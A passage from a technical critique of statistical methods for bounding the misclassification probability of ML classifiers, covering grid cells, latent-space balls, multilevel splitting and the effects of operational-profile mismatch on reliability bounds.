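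where the integral runs over the cell, I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and OP(x | x is in c) describes how inputs are distributed within the cell. They assume that this distribution is uniform, because inputs so close together should differ only by noise. They acknowledge that natural variation, such as changing light, may follow another pattern.

The engineer then draws n random inputs from the cell and runs the classifier on them. The estimate of λᵢ is the share of wrong answers, and its variance is

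V[λᵢ] = λᵢ(1 − λᵢ) / (n − 1)

With 5 wrong answers in 100, λᵢ is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.022, but with no wrong answers both are zero. At 95% confidence, 100 correct answers still allow an error rate of up to about 3%. This does little harm over tens of thousands of cells, because other cells show error rates above their true ones and the variance formula is right on average. It matters when a few cells hold much of the probability. A cell with 10% of the OP and 1,000 correct answers could still add 0.0003 to λ, but the calculation treats its contribution as zero, with no uncertainty.

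Counting wrong answers requires the cell's true label. If the cell contains labelled data points, it takes their label. If those points have different labels, contrary to the assumption of one label per cell, the model conservatively sets the cell's unastuteness to 1. Most cells contain no data points, because the 4,674 points can occupy at most 4,674 of the 62,500 cells, which leaves at least 57,826 (92.5%) empty.

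In an empty cell, the engineer takes the classifier's most frequent prediction for the random inputs as the true label. Dong and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this assumption makes the most frequent prediction correct, given enough draws. But with ten classes, random guessing is right only 10% of the time, so a classifier could satisfy the assumption by giving the correct label to 15% of a cell and the same wrong label to the other 85%. The engineer would then adopt the wrong label and estimate the unastuteness as 0.15 when the true value is 0.85.

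If the classifier mislabels an entire empty cell, all the votes agree and the estimate is zero. The method can detect an error in an empty cell only if the classifier gives different answers within the cell.

A classifier that always answers "green" has a λ of 0.5 when half the square is red and all inputs are equally likely. The calculation gives every empty cell a perfect score, and about 2,337 red data points can reveal failures in at most that many cells. Each cell has an OP of 0.000016, so the estimate of λ is below 0.04. This classifier violates the assumption about random guessing, but the calculation would not reveal that.

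The vote can also count errors that do not exist. Suppose the true boundary is a vertical line through the middle of one column of cells and the classifier follows it perfectly. In each of the 250 cells in the column, each of the two labels gets about half the votes, so the estimated unastuteness is 0.5. If the OP is flat, the estimate of λ is 0.002, although the classifier never makes a mistake. The estimate also depends on the grid, since it would be 0.001 if the cells were half as wide and the boundary again ran through the middle of a column.

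Dong and colleagues concede that relying on the vote is a strong assumption where the input space has "failure regions" in which the classifier does very badly. They suggest finding a way to detect such regions or paying people to label more inputs. The separation estimate offers another option. Any point in the eight cells around a labelled point is at most 0.008 away from it in either coordinate, just under the estimated r of 0.008026. If that estimate were exactly right, all eight cells would share the point's label, and the data could be used to label up to two thirds of the square. But this step would fail if the true distance were even slightly smaller than the estimate.

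*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), a paper on training robust networks, points out that r-separation only rules out differently labelled inputs within a certain distance. An input may still be closer to another class than to the rest of its own. An engineer therefore can't safely label a cell beyond that distance by copying the label of the nearest data point.

### Adding up the cells

To combine the estimates, Dong and colleagues assume that all the OPᵢ and λᵢ are independent of one another. The overall estimate and its variance are then

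E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] · E[OPᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[OPᵢ] + E[OPᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[OPᵢ] )

The first term in the variance is the uncertainty about how often inputs fall in the cell, the second is the uncertainty about how often the classifier fails there, and the third is their product. Without independence, the formula would need another term for every pair of cells whose errors are correlated.

The last step is to treat λ as normally distributed. Dong and colleagues argue that the product of two independent normal variables is approximately normal and that a sum of many such terms is normal too. The upper bound is then

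upper bound = E[λ] + z · √V[λ]

where z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

The average cell unastuteness (ACU), calculated for comparison, is the mean of λᵢ with every cell weighted equally. In a hypothetical example with four cells whose unastuteness is 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.10, the ACU is 0.03. If the cells' OPs are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, λ is lower, at 0.014, because inputs seldom fall in the worst cell. The two measures are equal when the OP is the same for every cell.

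### Results on three datasets

Dong and colleagues apply the method to the Siemens example and to two more synthetic datasets, DS-1 (sparse) and DS-2 (dense). The calculation takes about 0.04 seconds per cell, or roughly 40 minutes for 62,500 cells. The last row of the table gives the bound recalculated from the printed mean and variance.

| | Siemens example | DS-1 | DS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
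| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Estimated r | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Side of a cell | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Number of cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| ACU | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Printed 97.5% upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Bound recalculated from the printed variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

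In the Siemens example, the estimate of λ is 64% higher than the ACU. Dong and colleagues explain that the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where the data are also densest. In DS-1, where the OP is nearly flat, the two figures differ by only 3%.

The printed bounds do not follow from the printed variances. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002. Adding 1.96 standard deviations (0.0039) to the estimate of 0.004891 gives an upper bound of 0.0088, but the printed bound is 0.004899. That is only 0.000008 above the estimate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.000004. The same is true of DS-1 and DS-2 to within rounding. The column headed "variance" therefore seems to hold standard deviations.

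The variance formula supports this reading. With a smoothing width of 0.2, no cell in the Siemens example can have an OP above 0.000064. Even if the engineer drew only two inputs from each cell, the variance would be at most about 0.0000003, less than a tenth of the printed value. So probably the method does produce the narrow bound and the error is in the column heading.

### An upper bound below the test error

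In all three datasets, the test error is higher than the printed upper bound on λ. It is 3.7 times the bound in the Siemens example and nearly ten times the bound in DS-1. Recalculating the bounds from the printed variances would bring only the DS-2 bound above the test error, and only slightly.

If the test data are a fair sample from the OP, their error rate is an estimate of λ, and robustness around correctly labelled points is no reason to expect λ to be lower. Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe their estimate of λ as a middle point between the ACU and the test error, and take the low ACU as a sign that the classifiers are robust.

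Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the test set was very small. If a fifth of the 4,674 points had been held back for testing, an error rate of 0.0180 would mean about 17 errors in 935 tests. A true λ of 0.0049 would produce between four and five errors on average, and the probability of 17 or more would be less than 1 in 100,000.

So either the test data do not represent the OP, which makes the comparison meaningless, or the upper bound is wrong. The vote in empty cells could easily make the bound too low. One error among 935 test inputs adds 0.0011 to the test error. If the same input is used to label a cell, it can raise that cell's unastuteness to 1, but this adds only about 0.000016 to λ when the OP is flat. The surrounding empty cells take their labels from the same classifier that made the error.

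However, results from Siedel and colleagues suggest that the Liverpool estimate of 0.49% may be roughly right. The group trained random forests on the Siemens points and tested them on held-out points, repeating this 1,200 times. The average error was 0.47%, far below the Liverpool test error of 1.8%, which may come from an unrepresentative test set. But the two groups trained different forests, so the agreement between 0.47% and 0.49% could be a coincidence. It also doesn't support a margin of 0.000008.

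Siedel and colleagues also measured local robustness without the vote. They made ten noisy copies of each test point, moving each copy by up to 0.004013, and kept the original label. The average error rose from 0.47% to 0.60%. Because the labels come from the data, this method counts errors even in regions where the classifier is consistently wrong, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of existing points.

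The definition of λ is clear, but their objection that the Liverpool measure lacks a distinct interpretation does apply to the number the procedure returns. In empty cells, that number measures how often the classifier's predictions differ from its own majority prediction, which equals its error rate only if the majority prediction is correct.

### Why the interval is so narrow

Estimating an error rate of 0.0049 with a standard deviation of 0.000004 would require about 300 million labelled inputs in ordinary testing, but the dataset has only 4,674. The additional precision comes from unlabelled random inputs and from the assumption that errors in different cells are independent.

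Independent errors largely cancel in a sum. If 400 cells contribute equally to λ and each contribution is typically wrong by 10%, the total will typically be wrong by only 0.5%, because some contributions are too high and others too low. If all 400 are wrong by 10% in the same direction, the total is also wrong by 10%.

It is reasonable to treat the errors from testing as independent, because the engineer draws random inputs separately in each cell. But the errors in the OPs are correlated, because all the OPs are estimated from the same data points, and each point influences cells more than 50 places away. For 4,674 points spread evenly over the square, and ignoring its edges, the estimated OP of a cell has a standard deviation of about 1.5%. The correlation between the errors of neighbouring cells is above 0.999, and even for cells 25 places apart it is about 0.88. If the cells in which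 the classifier fails are close together, their OPs will be too high or too low together. This shared error alone would give λ a standard deviation of about 0.00007, more than 15 times the printed figure.

Wrong labels also occur in groups. If the classifier mislabels a whole patch of 5 × 5 empty cells and the OP is flat, the patch adds 0.0004 to the true λ and nothing to the estimate. That 0.0004 is 50 times the distance between the estimate and the printed bound. If the 4,674 points are scattered uniformly at random, any given patch of that size has about a 15% chance of containing none of them.

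Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence largely to keep the mathematics manageable, and that the assumption is hard to justify in practice. They argue that other reliability models that partition the input space also make it and still give useful results. They expect that Bayesian estimators with joint priors, which describe beliefs about many cells at once, could relax the assumption. In a project workshop talk, *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) said that the model's six assumptions need evidence specific to each application.

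Precedent is a weak justification for the independence assumption. The assumption hardly affects the estimate of λ, but it largely determines the width of the interval, which matters because the Siemens challenge required an upper bound. Replacing the assumption with joint priors would widen the interval but would not correct the labels in empty cells.

Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method for assessing machine learning software is equally rigorous but makes weaker assumptions. Ordinary testing on labelled inputs gives less detail because it does not show where the classifier is fragile, but to bound λ it needs only a sample that represents the OP, independent tests and correct labels. With 17 errors in 935 tests, ordinary testing would give a 97.5% upper bound of about 0.029, six times the bound from the cell-based model.

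## Extending the estimate to images

The two-dimensional example had 250 cells along each side of the square, or 62,500 in all. A third input would raise the number to 250³, nearly 16 million, and every further input would multiply it by 250. An image has one input per pixel, or three per pixel if it is in colour.

### Too many cells

For the handwritten digits in MNIST, Dong and colleagues take r to be 0.369, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and use regions with a radius of 0.3. Each region is a grid cell 0.6 wide, so two cells cover the range of one pixel. Even a grid this coarse has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, because each image has 784 pixels. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values each, and the radius there is 0.1. Five cells cover the range of each value, so the grid has 5³⁰⁷² cells, or about 10²¹⁴⁷.

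Nearly all of these cells contain only visual noise, so their OP is practically zero. An engineer could ignore them but couldn't list the rest, because nobody can describe in pixel values which images a camera might produce. MNIST's 70,000 images and CIFAR-10's 60,000 are also far too few to estimate a probability density in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Compressing the images

Dong and colleagues argue that an image's features determine its label, and that a much shorter description can capture those features. They get this description from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Training makes the reconstruction resemble the original and keeps the lists close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that similar lists usually decode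 to similar images. Each list is a point in the latent space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

The procedure for images is as follows:

1. Encode every image in the dataset as a latent point.
2. Fit a kernel density estimate to the latent points, and use the density at each point as its weight, wᵢ.
3. Decode each latent point into a "clean" image that keeps the main features of the original.
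4. Draw a norm ball around the decoded image in pixel space, with a radius smaller than r.
5. Pick k balls at random, with replacement, and estimate the unastuteness λᵢ of each one, using the original image's label as the true label.
6. Combine the results in a weighted average:

E[λ] = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This removes one weakness of the two-dimensional version. Each ball now has a label from the dataset, so the classifier's own majority prediction no longer has to serve as the truth. However, the balls now cover only the regions around images already collected, rather than the whole input space, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the set of balls this way can introduce bias.

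### Searching a ball for rare errors

In the two-dimensional example, the engineer estimated λᵢ by drawing random points from the cell and counting mistakes. This works badly when mistakes are rare. If the classifier is wrong on one point in a billion, a million random points will almost certainly contain no error.

For images, the Liverpool group uses adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted from rare-event statistics in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. The method expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a score that shows how close the classifier is to a mistake. A classifier gives each possible label a number and chooses the label with the highest. The score s(x) is the highest number among the wrong labels minus the number for the right label. It is negative when the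 classifier is right and reaches zero where the classifier starts to be wrong.

With Webb and colleagues' preferred settings, the program starts by drawing 10,000 random points from the ball. It ranks them by score and keeps the top tenth. The lowest score among these 1,000 points becomes the first level, and the probability that a random point scores at least that high is about 0.1.

The program then copies survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again. To spread the copies out, it moves each one through up to 1,000 small random steps, canceling any step that would leave the ball or drop below the current level. After enough steps, the points are close to a random sample from the part of the ball above that level. The program then sets the next level so that about a tenth of these points reach it. This continues until the level reaches zero, and the last factor is the share of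 points that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if three levels each have a probability of 0.1 and the final share is 0.4, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

If the ball contains no errors, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, P_min. Once the running product falls below P_min, the program stops and treats the probability as zero.

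The method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verification had already checked for violations. It had found that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion points missed the 8 rarest. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On image networks, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

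The smallest probabilities have no such check, because they are too small to estimate by plain sampling. In theory the method is unbiased if the points at every level are a perfect random sample and the score varies continuously. If the 10,000 points at each level were also independent, an estimate that took 19 levels would have a relative standard error of about 13%. In practice the points are not fully independent, because they descend from a limited number of survivors. Webb and colleagues found that rarer errors and larger images needed more random steps. The program could also miss a small pocket of errors if the scores around it were low, because it would discard points there at an early level.

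They suggested using the network's gradients to choose better steps. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, lists later work that includes *Gradient-informed neural network statistical robustness estimation*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset.

More recent results show that the choice of score and levels can also make the estimate too high. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested subset simulation, a close relative of adaptive multilevel splitting, on 100 MNIST images. A million random perturbations of each image gave a reference value of 0.0040 for the average error probability. Subset simulation gave 0.0096 and produced false positives on 70 images. Wang and her co-authors attribute this to a badly chosen threshold in settings they had taken from an earlier study, so the result does not show that this family of methods overestimates in general.

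Their alternative replaces the score with a measure of how close a point lies to known failures in a learned representation. Its average error was about 0.00001, but it used around 50% more queries and needs examples of failures to start. Under the stated assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate will ever be 20 or more times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, and a safety assessor worries more about understating the danger than exaggerating it.

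### Sampling where proof fails

Dong and colleagues compared splitting with two other tools, ERAN and DeepFool, on four networks. They trained two networks on each dataset, one normally and one adversarially. In adversarial training, developers replace the training images with versions altered by an attack, so that the network learns to classify those correctly too. ERAN is a formal verifier, which tries to prove that a ball contains no errors. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter its label. The table gives the results for one test image per network.

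| Network | Radius of ball | Error probability from splitting | Smallest change found by DeepFool | Certified by ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | No |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | No |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | No |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | No |

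ERAN certified none of the four balls, although splitting gave error probabilities between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²² for three of them. ERAN gives the same result for a ball in which 42% of the points are errors as for one in which errors are almost impossible to find. This is the main argument for sampling, because someone deciding whether to use a network would treat the two very differently.

However, the two smallest numbers are probably not measurements. They come from different networks and datasets, yet they are almost identical and both match e⁻⁵⁰ (1.929 × 10⁻²²), as one would expect if the program had a cut-off at that value and reported it after finding no errors. In that case, neither splitting nor DeepFool found an error inside these two balls, and ERAN could not prove that there were none. 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ looks like a real estimate, with 18 levels at 0.1 and a final share of 0.585.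 If so, that ball contains at least one error, and ERAN was right not to certify it.

The difference between error rates of 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²² is irrelevant to the pmi, because the average depends on the balls with sizeable error rates, which plain sampling can measure. Sampling 100 random points from each of 70,000 balls would require 7 million classifier runs and, at an average error rate of 0.0005, find about 3,500 mistakes. Splitting took 0.43 seconds per ball for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, or more than 8 hours for 70,000 MNIST balls and nearly 47 hours for 25,000 CIFAR-10 balls.

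### Results for whole networks

The next table lists the estimated pmi alongside the ordinary test error. The last column is the average of the smallest changes that DeepFool found.

| Network | Test error | Balls sampled (k) | Estimated pmi | Average smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 70,000 | 0.000474 | 0.1979 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 70,000 | 0.000177 | 0.5141 |
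| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0854 | 25,000 | 0.3152 | 0.0318 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 25,000 | 0.0968 | 0.3368 |

Adversarial training lowers the pmi by a factor of about three on both datasets, and DeepFool then needs much larger changes to alter a label. Dong and colleagues conclude that both methods reflect the improvement in robustness. They left ERAN out of this comparison because running it on so many balls would have taken too long.

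The estimates are hard to reconcile with the test errors. For the normally trained networks, the pmi is 50 times lower than the test error on MNIST and 3.7 times higher on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, the test error should be a fairly precise estimate of the pmi if the images represent the OP. On CIFAR-10, the two measures also rank the networks in opposite order, because adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but reduces the pmi by more than two thirds.

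The MNIST estimate is also lower than the error rate on the images from which the balls were made. The normally trained network had a training error of 0.0051 on 60,000 images and a test error of 0.0235 on 10,000. It therefore misclassified about 541 of the 70,000 images, or 0.77%, which is 16 times the estimated pmi.

### Counting the profile twice

Most of the discrepancy on MNIST comes from the weights. Dong and colleagues also calculated the ACU, which is the same average with equal weights. For the normally trained MNIST network, the ACU was higher than the test error of 0.0235. The weights therefore reduce the estimate to about a fiftieth of the unweighted figure or less.

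The average should not weight each ball by its OP, because that counts the profile twice. The centres of the balls come from the dataset, which is supposed to be a fair sample from the OP, so a ball picked at random is already more likely to come from a common region than from a rare one. The two-dimensional version did not have this problem, because each cell entered the sum once, however many data points it contained.

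Take two regions of equal volume, one with 90% of the OP and an error rate of 0.001, the other with 10% of the OP and an error rate of 0.2. The true pmi is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

About 90% of the sampled balls will be in the common region, and each of them will also have nine times the weight of a ball in the rare region. The estimate approaches

(0.9² × 0.001 + 0.1² × 0.2) / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.0034

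This is only a sixth of the true value. If the classifier made most of its mistakes in the common region, the estimate would be too high instead.

Something similar could easily happen with handwritten digits. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of the ten digits, but people write a 1 in fewer different ways than most other digits, so the 1s may lie closer together in the latent space. In eight dimensions, a cluster 1.8 times narrower in every direction is about 100 times denser. If the 1s formed such a cluster, they would receive about 92% of the weight, although they make up only about 10% of the images. The estimate would then mostly reflect the error rate on 1s, which are easy to recognise.

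When the dataset does not represent the OP, the average should be weighted by the density of the OP divided by the density of the dataset, so that images the developers over-collected count for less. Dong and colleagues fit the OP to the same dataset that supplies the balls. The two densities are therefore equal and every weight should be 1, so the unweighted average is correct.

The weights also mix two spaces, because they are densities in the latent space while the balls are in pixel space. A ball corresponds to a large region of the latent space where the decoder produces nearly the same image from a wide range of latent points, but a ball of the same size may correspond to a tiny region elsewhere. The probability that an input falls in a ball depends on the size of this region as well as the density there.

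### Too little uncertainty

The published variance for the weighted average is

V[λ] = [1 / (k − 1)] · (Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]²)

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the weighted spread of the error rates. Dividing it by k − 1 is reasonable if all k balls have a similar influence on the average. When a few balls have most of the weight, the average is much less certain than the formula implies.

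Suppose an engineer samples 1,000 balls, 10 with a weight of 1,000 and 990 with a weight of 1. The 10 heavy balls carry 91% of the total weight. A standard measure of the effective number of observations, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², gives about 12, but the formula divides by 999. If the error rates are unrelated to the weights, dividing by 999 makes the standard deviation about nine times too small.

Dong and colleagues report that the variance for MNIST oscillates as k increases, and attribute this to the uneven weights. A newly sampled ball with a very large weight can shift the whole estimate, and the formula does not account for such a ball until it appears in the sample.

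The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in each λᵢ and in each weight. The paper defends this omission for cases where both estimators are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than the number of balls available. But for MNIST k is 70,000, the size of the entire dataset, so the stated interval is bound to be narrow. Because no λᵢ can be greater than 1, the formula cannot put the 97.5% upper bound for the normally trained MNIST network above 0.00064, which is 37 times lower than the test error.

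### Noisy copies in place of real images

The high figure for CIFAR-10 probably reflects what is inside the balls. The weights do not explain it, since the OP is flatter there and the pmi is close to the ACU. To calculate λᵢ, the program draws points uniformly from the ball, as it did for the cells in two dimensions. Those cells were only 0.004 wide, so it hardly mattered where in the cell a point lay. An MNIST ball, however, has a radius of 0.3, and the average change across a random point's 784 pixels is almost always between 0.14 and 0.16, before any clipping to the permitted range. The sampled images are therefore very noisy digits, with a negligible chance that any is as clean as a real MNIST image.

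Even the centre of the ball is a decoded image, not a real one. A decoder working from only 16 numbers cannot reproduce the detail of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones. The figure of 0.3152 could come from the blur, the noise or both. Measuring the classifier's error rate on the decoded images before adding noise would help separate the two effects.

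The uniform distribution might be acceptable for a camera whose sensor added independent noise of this size to every pixel, but changes in light or viewpoint affect many pixels together. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this assumption by proposing a conservative estimator for cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

### A decision tree for hospital admissions

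Dong and colleagues also tried the method on CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Its model is a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. The estimated pmi increased with the radius of the balls. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling with 100,000 points, and the new method found rare errors more easily at very small radii.

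With so few inputs, plain sampling is a practical way to check the calculation. A tree is also a hard case for multilevel splitting, because its scores change in jumps and the theory requires a score that varies continuously. But the agreement shows only that two ways of sampling perturbed inputs give similar answers. Dong and colleagues consider it natural that larger disturbances cause more errors. That is true for a measure of robustness, but the pmi is the probability that the model will be wrong about the next patient, which does not depend on the radius an engineer chooses. Checking the pmi would require a sample of real patients whose correct classifications are known.

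## When the operational profile is wrong or changes

The cell-based model takes its weights from the operational profile (OP), and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs test inputs drawn from it. Dong and colleagues concede that the available data may not represent the OP.

### Why collected data seldom match the profile

Balanced training sets and uncertainty about future use can cause the mismatch, and so can collecting data in a different setting from the one where the product will work. For an underwater case study, Dong and colleagues collected training images in a simulated pool that was larger than the simulated tank used for the robot's missions, because they wanted a wider range of scenes. This is sensible for training, but how often a view appears in the pool is a poor guide to how often it appears in the tank.

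Rare conditions can be missing from the data altogether. If one operational image in 10,000 shows a cloud of silt, even a random sample of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. A team that keeps its robot ashore during storms will have no images of stormy water, however many it collects.

### Repairing the data

Dong and colleagues suggest turning such data into an "operational dataset" that represents the OP, for example by reweighting it. In the invented example of the underwater robot, a test set with equal numbers of clear, cloudy and murky images gave an error rate of 3.7%. At the site where 90% of images are clear, 9% cloudy and 1% murky, the weights are 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03, and the weighted error rate is 0.28%. For the estuary, the weights are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the weighted error rate is 3.25%. The engineer can therefore use the same test results for both sites, provided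 that they know the share of each condition and have images of every condition, since reweighting cannot make up for a condition missing from the data.

The profile's shares can come from experts or from records of similar products. Experts are bad at judging very small probabilities, and records help only if people used the older product in much the same way. Simulators and generative models can supply missing images, but someone still has to decide how often each condition should appear. The images must also be realistic enough that the classifier makes the same mistakes on them as on real ones.

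Engineers can also estimate the OP while the system is running. Dong and colleagues consider this manageable because it requires no manual labelling. However, engineers still need labels to measure the error rate in a condition that proves more common than expected, and this information arrives only after deployment.

For sudden changes, they recommend adding a change-point detector, which monitors a stream of data for shifts in its distribution. If silt clouds go from appearing in one image in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the detector needs about 3,300 independent images on average before the evidence favours the new rate by 100 to 1. In practice it needs more, because neighbouring video frames are not independent.

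### How far the failure probability can move

The total variation distance between two profiles P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two:

d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of inputs A

The total variation distance between two profiles is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. When the profiles are lists of shares, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For the robot's two sites, it is (0.40 + 0.11 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.40.

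Let E be the set of all inputs that the classifier mislabels. The probability of misclassification per input (pmi), λ, is then P(E) under one profile and Q(E) under the other. Since E is one of the sets A in the definition,

|λ_P − λ_Q| = |P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ d(P, Q)

The two sides are equal if the classifier fails on exactly those inputs that are more common under one of the profiles. So even if an assessor proved that λ is zero under the estimated profile, λ could be as high as d under the real one. Without other information about where the errors are, a claim that λ is at most 0.0001 requires a profile accurate to within 0.0001.

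That accuracy is hard to achieve. Even with two equally common conditions, it would take 25 million independent operational inputs to estimate their shares with a standard error of 0.0001. For a condition that makes up 0.1% of use, it would take about 100,000.

An assessor who knows limits on the error rates can bound the change in λ more tightly. If only the shares of known conditions change, and the error rate in every condition lies between a and b, λ can change by at most (b − a) · d. For the robot, this bound is 0.099 × 0.40 = 0.0396, compared with an actual change of 0.0297. If the error rate were at most 1% in every condition, shares accurate to within d = 0.01 would keep the change in λ to at most 0.0001.

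This may help to explain some conflicting results for conventional software. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) reviews them. Musa found that the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile. Pietrantuono and his co-authors attribute the disagreement to differences in models and case studies. One such difference could be how evenly failures are spread. The profile hardly matters if a program fails about equally often in all conditions, but it matters a great deal if one condition is much worse than the rest.

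### A rare condition underestimated tenfold

Suppose a classifier never errs on ordinary images but mislabels 20% of those with silt clouds. The team believes silt appears in one image in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000. It would calculate a λ of 0.00002 when the real λ is 0.0002, even though the total variation distance between the believed and true profiles is only 0.0009.

The team now runs the 29,956 tests needed for 95% confidence that λ is below 0.0001, choosing images according to its own profile. About three of them will show silt, and the classifier has a 55% chance of passing every test. If it does, the team will claim that λ is below 0.0001 when it is really 0.0002. The number of tests was chosen so that a classifier with λ of 0.0001 or more would pass them all at most 5% of the time, but that limit holds only if the images come from the real profile. In that case about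 30 would show silt, and this classifier would have a 0.25% chance of passing.

### A bound for a different profile

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because a reactor's protection system has to respond to several kinds of incident and nobody knows exactly how often each will occur. The safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that test demands follow the same distribution as real ones. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows what an engineer can still claim when the two distributions differ.

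Their method divides demands into separate classes. The engineer supplies the number of failure-free tests in each class (nᵢ), each class's share of the new profile (pᵢ), and the required confidence (1 − α). The probability of failure on demand (pfd) within each class, qᵢ, is unknown, and the overall pfd is Σ pᵢqᵢ.

The method looks for the highest overall pfd that is compatible with the tests, which means that the chance of passing all of them must be at least α. This chance is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)ⁿⁱ. Replacing each term with exp(−nᵢqᵢ), which is never smaller, makes the answer slightly more cautious and turns the condition into a simple budget:

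Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

Each unit of this budget raises the overall pfd by pᵢ/nᵢ if it goes to class i. In the worst case, the entire budget therefore goes to the class with the highest ratio, which gives

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

When the test and operational profiles match, each class's share in operation divided by its number of tests is 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, so the bound is the usual ln(1/α)/N. Otherwise, the bound is S times as large, where S is the highest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in the tests.

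In the silt example, S is about 10, so the 95% bound after 29,956 failure-free tests is about 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Only 27 more tests on silty images, without a failure, would bring the bound back to 0.0001. If the classifier mislabels 20% of silty images, it will almost certainly fail at least one of these additional tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo recommend such extra tests for rare classes. In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only 6 of them in the rarest class, which gives a 95% bound of 0.001. If that class's share of demands rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, while an older formula by Ehrenberger gives a far too optimistic 0.0021. Adding 300 tests in the rare class lowers the new bound to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests in each of the five classes, which increases the total by half, keeps the bound at 0.001 for any profile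 in which no class's share rises by more than 10 percentage points.

An engineer who knows only that no class makes up more than a share p_max of operational inputs needs (p_max / target) · ln(1/α) tests in every class. With ten classes, none above 30%, a target of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 899 tests per class, or 8,990 in total, about three times as many as with a known profile.

If nobody has tested a class of inputs, the worst case is that the system fails on every input in that class, which adds the class's entire share of inputs to the bound on the probability of failure. A claimed bound of 0.0001 is therefore impossible if untested conditions might make up more than one input in 10,000.

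The method also assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same, which is more plausible for well-defined plant incidents than for "murky water". It covers only failure-free tests, but an image classifier with a modest error rate is likely to fail some tests. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that segments of program code can replace demand classes. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) had applied this idea with an earlier reliability theory. Using code segments is of little help for an ordinary neural network, because it runs the same code on every image.

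### Allowing for the mismatch in CBI

Existing CBI theorems assume a constant operational profile. In the 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues call changes to the profile a major challenge and suggest that Bishop and Povyakalo's work could be adapted to CBI.

If no class is more than S times as common in operation as in the tests, and the failure probability within each class stays the same, λ in operation is at most S times λ under the test profile. An assessor who needs confidence in a bound p_req on λ in operation can therefore use CBI to establish the stricter bound p_req/S under the test profile.

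This can require many more tests. In the earlier CBI example, the assessor was 90% confident that λ was at most 0.0001 and needed 2,663 failure-free tests to be 99% confident that it was at most 0.001. To allow for an S of 5, the assessor must establish a bound of 0.0002, which takes about 24,000 tests. With an S of 10, the required bound is 0.0001, the same as in the prior belief, and no number of tests can raise the confidence above 90%.

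### Learning the profile from use

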